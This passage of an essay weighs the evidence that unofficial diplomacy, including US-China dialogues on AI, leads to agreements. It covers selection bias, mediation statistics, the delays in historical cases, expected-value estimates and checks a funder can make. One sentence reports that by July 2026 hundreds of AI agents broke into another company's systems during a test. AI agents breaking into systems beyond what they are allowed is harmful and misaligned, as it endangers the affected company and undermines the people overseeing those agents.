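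Most accounts of success come from conveners, who need to raise money for the next round. Founders Pledge acknowledges that self-promotion makes some of their claims hard to evaluate. It also has an interest, since it gave or advised on a $100,000 grant to the Brookings dialogue. It says it doesn't offer a definitive case that such talks work. Officials can be biased in the other direction, since a diplomat who negotiated a treaty may forget that the best idea in it came from a professor.

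The timing of dialogues also makes their effects hard to judge. Beijing is presumably more willing to let its scholars attend when it wants better relations, so the same decision may produce both a dialogue and an agreement, even if the dialogue contributes nothing. Donors can also fund talks because relations are deteriorating. Those talks may look useless even if they prevented something worse, which was part of the difficulty in judging MacArthur's grants.

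Finally, people tend to study the dialogues that seem to have worked. Founders Pledge lists three examples of unofficial talks that led to official ones: Pugwash, the psychologist Herbert Kelman's workshops for Israelis and Palestinians before the Oslo Accords, and US-Iran talks before the 2015 nuclear deal. Nobody keeps a similar list of dialogues that ended without results. Three successes would be impressive out of 30 attempts but not out of 3,000, and the list doesn't show how many attempts there were.

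### What the statistics on mediation show

Comparing many conflicts at once should help with some of these problems. Böhmelt described *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (2010) as a first large statistical study of this question. It compared mediation by officials, mediation by private individuals and organisations, and combinations of the two. Its measures of success included a ceasefire, a partial settlement and a full settlement, according to *The Impact and Diversity of Mediation Leverage* (Landwehr, 2019).

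Official mediation tended to work best of the tracks used alone, which Böhmelt attributed to governments' greater leverage and resources. Adding unofficial efforts to official mediation could multiply the success rate by 1.2, the figure Founders Pledge cites. If official mediation alone succeeded 30% of the time, for example, the combination would succeed 36% of the time, or one extra success in about 17 attempts. That would be a very good return on a few hundred thousand dollars.

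The figure is weak evidence that unofficial talks caused the extra successes. Suppose there are 100 conflicts with mediators, half of them easy and half hard. Officials settle 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and unofficial groups make no difference. The groups prefer promising conflicts, so they join 30 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones.

| Who mediates | Easy conflicts | Hard conflicts | Settled | Success rate |
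|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials and unofficial groups | 30 | 20 | 22 | 44% |
| Officials alone | 20 | 30 | 18 | 36% |

In this invented example, useless talks seem to make mediation 1.2 times as effective. A fairly mild preference is enough to produce that result. Founders Pledge suggests that organisers may choose "low hanging fruit" to show success.

Böhmelt used a Heckman model to deal with part of the selection problem. The model first estimates how likely each conflict is to attract mediators. It then estimates how well mediation works, correcting for unmeasured factors that affect both. This addresses differences between conflicts with mediators and conflicts without them, but it does not by itself explain why unofficial groups join some mediation efforts and not others, which is the problem in the table. A researcher can adjust for recorded differences, such as the number of deaths,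 but hardly anyone records how much two leaders privately want a deal.

The bias may also run the other way. Gartner and Bercovitch argue in *Overcoming obstacles to peace* that mediation makes settlements last longer, but that a simple comparison would hide this because mediators get the tough cases, in which any settlement is likely to be short-lived. If unofficial groups take on conflicts that officials have given up on, their real contribution could be larger than 1.2 suggests.

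Böhmelt's study also covers only mediation, so its results would not include a better intelligence assessment or a clearer definition of an AI incident, either of which might be a useful outcome of US-China talks.

Landwehr's explanation may be more useful to donors than his number. He distinguishes direct leverage, such as sanctions, aid or threats, from indirect leverage, which comes from how the parties see the mediator and includes legitimacy and cultural ties. He argues that Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general who tried to mediate in Syria in 2012, had enough indirect leverage to bring the parties to the negotiating table but lacked the direct leverage to get an agreement. Scholars at an unofficial dialogue have even less direct leverage, so they may do more to help official talks begin than to help them succeed.

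Counting agreements is also an incomplete way to measure success. Ruhe (2021), in *Impeding fatal violence through third-party diplomacy*, notes that most research asks whether mediation makes a signed agreement more likely. But a signed agreement may not last. The United States, for example, left the Iran nuclear deal. Ruhe also notes that there are eight diplomatic interventions per African conflict on average, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with the result.

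### Talks in the Middle East that produced no agreement

In *Talking to the Enemy*, a 2007 book for RAND, Dalia Dassa Kaye studied unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, looking at what happened to the participants as well as what governments signed. Founders Pledge quotes her conclusion that the Middle Eastern talks mainly created "a vast network of influential policy elites" who were more open to cooperation on security. She found much less evidence that these talks had changed government policy.

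Arms control in the Middle East shows the difference. In 1992 Israel and some Arab states began official talks on arms control and regional security, and experts and officials discussed the same subjects at unofficial meetings. The official talks broke down in 1995, largely because Egypt wanted to discuss Israel's nuclear weapons and Israel wanted peace with its neighbours first. Some of the unofficial meetings continued, but the region still has no arms-control agreement of the kind they discussed.

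The Egyptian and Israeli experts understood the dispute very well, so ignorance of each other's positions does not seem to have caused their failure. Their governments wanted different things, and the experts had no authority to change that.

Kaye's finding is still encouraging for a donor who mainly wants to build expertise. But people who agree to meet an enemy may already be more open to cooperation than their colleagues, so some of the apparent effect could come from who accepted the invitation. A convener could check this by asking participants the same questions before the first meeting and a year after the last one. The results would be more informative if the survey included people who were invited but couldn't attend.

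### How long the results took

The table compares the main cases, including two in which no agreement followed.

| Work | First funded work | First related agreement or law | Years between | Evidence that the work mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, on nuclear tests | 1957 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 6 | Weak, since governments had already proposed a partial ban |
| Pugwash, on missile defence | 1957 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 15 | Moderate, with little evidence of what Soviet leaders thought |
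| Carnegie's programme on avoiding nuclear war | 1983 | Nunn-Lugar Act, 1991 | 8 | Good for the law's timing, weaker for its existence |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI | 2019 | Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | 5 | Weak, since the American position was already public |
| Pacific Forum's US-China nuclear dialogue | By 2013 | None beyond general statements and promises to talk | At least 13 so far | No agreement to explain |
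| Unofficial talks on Middle Eastern arms control | Early 1990s | None | More than 30 so far | No agreement to explain |

The first four delays average eight and a half years, but a donor should not expect an agreement after that time, because the average leaves out every dialogue that has yet to produce one and every dialogue that closed without one.

The measured delay between dialogue and policy also depends heavily on the starting date. Americans did not present their paper on missile defence to the Pugwash meeting in India until 1964, eight years before the ABM treaty. President Bush signed the Nunn-Lugar law only 23 days after Ashton Carter briefed the senators, but eight years of meetings had already put the right people in touch.

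### Slow work on a fast technology

A delay of five to fifteen years looks too long for a technology that can change in months. Brookings proposed its dialogue in 2019 partly in response to a program that played Go. By July 2026, hundreds of AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. A 2019 memo on what military AI could do would be of little use in a crisis today.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the work will stop being useful, either because the technology has changed too much or because the crisis has already come. An eight-year project then has a 43% chance of still being useful when it is finished. If the yearly chance is 30%, this falls to 6%, while a one-year project still has a 70% chance.

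Assessments of what AI systems can do and technical methods for testing them go out of date quickly, while personal contacts and rules about who may answer a message at night can last for decades. What Carnegie's grantees knew about nuclear weapons and about each other was still useful when the Soviet Union collapsed, though they had not been preparing for that.

A donor who expects a serious AI crisis within two years would do better to pay an existing group for a specific job, such as drafting and testing the notices for the US-China incident channel, than to start a new dialogue. The channel's details are still undecided, so even a one-year grant could help. A donor with a longer view could support the same group for several years and change its subject as the technology changes.

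This is an argument for flexible grants, but flexibility can also let a convener change the subject every year and never finish anything. One of Founders Pledge's open questions is how to make multi-year commitments while still holding grantees accountable. One possible compromise is to guarantee staff salaries for three years but approve topics and meetings one year at a time.

### A technology that companies build

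Governments built and owned nuclear weapons and decided who could use them, so a Soviet scientist who persuaded the leadership had persuaded the people who could stop a missile defence project. Persuading a president about AI may achieve less, because the president may only be able to ask a company to stop.

The Cold War comparison therefore works much better for agreements about nuclear command than for agreements about how companies train or release AI models. Governments decide how their nuclear command systems operate, even if they buy the software from companies, so a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons resembles older arms-control promises. For an agreement about companies' AI models, the two governments would first need laws that let them find out what the companies are doing and make them comply.

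Restraint would also cost more with AI. The Soviet Union saved money by giving up most of its missile defence, but an AI company that holds back a powerful model loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival. Its government may fear losing an economic advantage as well as a military one. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, no treaty can recover every copy.

The strongest similarity to the Cold War is that two countries matter far more than the rest. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that the United States and China account for most of the world's progress in AI, and that both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a 2023 summit in Britain. The paper treats the Cold War as evidence that rivals can cooperate. They can, but a donor can't infer from this how likely an agreement is when much of the relevant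 knowledge belongs to private companies.

One response is to invite people from the companies. Founders Pledge thinks some of the benefits of exchanging information may apply to private industry in fields where it leads, including advanced AI. Engineers could explain which promises their employers could keep, but they would also have commercial reasons to favour some rules over others. Competitors who agreed to delay a product might also break competition law, so a dialogue that includes company staff needs a lawyer present.

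### Estimating the benefit

A donor can combine these uncertainties in a simple formula for expected value:

benefit = (chance of helping − chance of harming) × effect of the agreement × size of the loss avoided

The first part is the net change in the chance of an agreement, because a dialogue might help two governments agree but might also spread disinformation or turn one of them against an idea. The second part is how much the agreement reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and the third is how bad the catastrophe would be.

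Suppose a donor gives $2 million, enough for 7 to 20 dialogue sessions. There is a 1.5% chance that the grant leads to an agreement that would not otherwise have happened, and a 0.5% chance that it prevents one that would have. The net gain is 1 percentage point. The agreement would cut the risk of a war that kills 100 million people by 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit is then:

1% × 1/10,000 × 100,000,000 = 100 lives

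Each life saved costs $20,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best health programmes in poor countries save a life for several thousand dollars, while American regulators often accept costs of more than $10 million for each death they expect to prevent. On these figures, the dialogue would save fewer lives per dollar than malaria prevention, but far more than much government spending on safety.

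None of the three inputs was measured. The 1% would be about right if one dialogue in ten came before an agreement and one in ten of those agreements depended on the dialogue. It is much lower than the odds for the historical cases, which is appropriate because those cases are famous for having apparently worked. Whether the 1 in 10,000 is cautious depends on the risk without an agreement. If there is a 5% chance of such a war over the next 20 years, the agreement would have to remove 1/500 of that risk. Experts disagree widely about the 5%, and nobody knows how much a particular hotline would change it.

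The next table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Assumption | Net change in the chance of an agreement | Cut in the risk of war | Deaths in the war | Expected lives saved | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 100 | $20,000 |
| The dialogue has less influence | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 10 | $200,000 |
| The agreement is nearly empty | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 1 | $2 million |
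| The grant only brings a 20-year agreement forward by two years | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 10 | $200,000 |
| Every input is ten times better | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | 100,000 | $20 |
| Every input is ten times worse | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | $20 million |
| Harm is likelier than help | −0.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | −50 | The grant does harm |

The cost of saving a life ranges from $20 to $20 million, a millionfold range, even though no input differs from the starting case by more than a factor of ten. A donor who wants to fund a project can always justify it with respectable-looking numbers. The last row matters even more, because a fairly small change in the chance of harm is enough to make a cost-effective grant a mistake.

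The worst harm the formula includes is also just a lost agreement. A false report that reached a president through a dialogue during a crisis could directly increase the risk of war, and might do more damage than the agreement could have prevented. On the other hand, the formula leaves out benefits that do not depend on an agreement, such as a warning that reaches the Pentagon in time.

The calculation is most useful for comparing similar proposals and finding which assumption most affects the result. If a grant looks good only assuming the agreement would be very effective, the donor should spend its time examining the proposed agreement rather than the convener's guest list. Donors should not rank a dialogue against a vaccine programme by the final number alone.

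### Whether a few successes can pay for many failures

Supporters of this work often accept that most dialogues will achieve little. They argue that one success on the scale of the Nunn-Lugar programme could justify dozens of failures, much as one very profitable company can cover an investor's losses on others. The arithmetic is sound, since in the starting case above the average would still be 100 lives saved per grant even if 99 grants in 100 made no difference.

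An investor eventually learns which companies made money and can change strategy, but a donor to unofficial diplomacy may never learn which grant succeeded, or whether any did. A portfolio with one enormous success could look much like a portfolio with none. In both cases, the donor might see no nuclear war, satisfied participants and a few encouraging anecdotes.

The field is also too small for anyone to observe the average result. If each $2 million grant has a 1% chance of making the difference, a donor would have to make 100 grants, costing $200 million, for a 63% chance of at least one success. At the field's present funding of $1 million to $4 million a year, that would take 50 to 200 years.

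Failed dialogues can also do harm beyond wasting the grant. An investor can lose only the amount invested, but a badly run dialogue can pass on a rival's disinformation or make officials unwilling to attend a better one. The argument that rare successes justify many failures therefore applies only to grants with a small and well-understood chance of harm.

Some donors will reasonably fund a small chance of preventing a nuclear war, and those who give to many causes don't need this one to succeed. This reasoning can justify funding the field, but it applies equally to good and bad dialogues, so donors need to choose between applicants based on something they can check.

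### What a funder can check

Evaluators of foreign aid have used five criteria since 1991: relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. *Evaluating Peace Mediation and Peacebuilding* discusses how to apply them to peace work and argues that doing so takes more than skill in evaluation methods. This is a good reason to choose at least one reviewer who has worked inside a defence or foreign ministry. Such a person can tell whether a briefing went to someone who makes decisions.

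Donors care most about a grant's impact, but it is the criterion they are least likely to observe. They can still look for the steps that would have to come before any impact.

| When | What to check | A good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Access to officials | Current or recent officials on both sides say they would read the convener's report | They may be friends of the convener |
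| Before | Plan for briefings | The convener names the offices it will brief and the questions they want answered | The plan may cover only the American side |
| Before | Risks | The convener can say which topics are off-limits and how it handles doubtful claims | Written rules may not survive a dinner |
| After | Briefings | An official asked a follow-up question or requested another meeting | Officials are often polite |
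| After | Participants' later roles | Former participants enter government and work on the subject | They might have got the job anyway |
| After | Wording in official texts | A distinctive phrase or idea appears first in the dialogue and later in an official document | Both may have taken it from somewhere else |

Before making the grant, a donor should speak to officials whom the convener did not suggest. Founders Pledge describes judging this kind of work as an "elusive craft", but a few conversations can still help. If a dialogue has run for six years and nobody on the relevant government desk has heard of it, the dialogue probably has trouble getting its ideas to policymakers.

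The donor can also ask the convener to write down, before the first meeting, which ideas it hopes to pass on, to whom and by when. This takes very little effort and makes it harder for the convener to claim credit later for whatever the governments happened to sign. The convener should be free to change its aims, provided it records when and why. If a dialogue was set up to produce a hotline but instead corrected a dangerous misunderstanding, it has done well, and a dated note of the change would make the convener's account easier to believe.

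After the grant, distinctive wording is probably the most informative evidence of influence, but only if someone also searches earlier texts for it. The idea of sealed seismic stations was specific enough to be strong evidence, whereas the phrase "human control" is weak evidence because the United States had already published the principle.

Participants' later careers are weaker evidence of a grant's value, for the same reason that a list of distinguished fellows is. It helps to ask those who entered government for an example of a decision they made differently because they took part.

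An independent reviewer could do most of this by interviewing a dozen participants and officials under a promise of confidentiality. Setting aside 3% of a $2 million grant would provide $60,000 for the review. The donor, not the convener, should choose the reviewer, and the interviews should include people who thought the dialogue was a waste of time.

Part of that money should pay for a second review about ten years later, when some of the officials will have retired and may be freer to talk.
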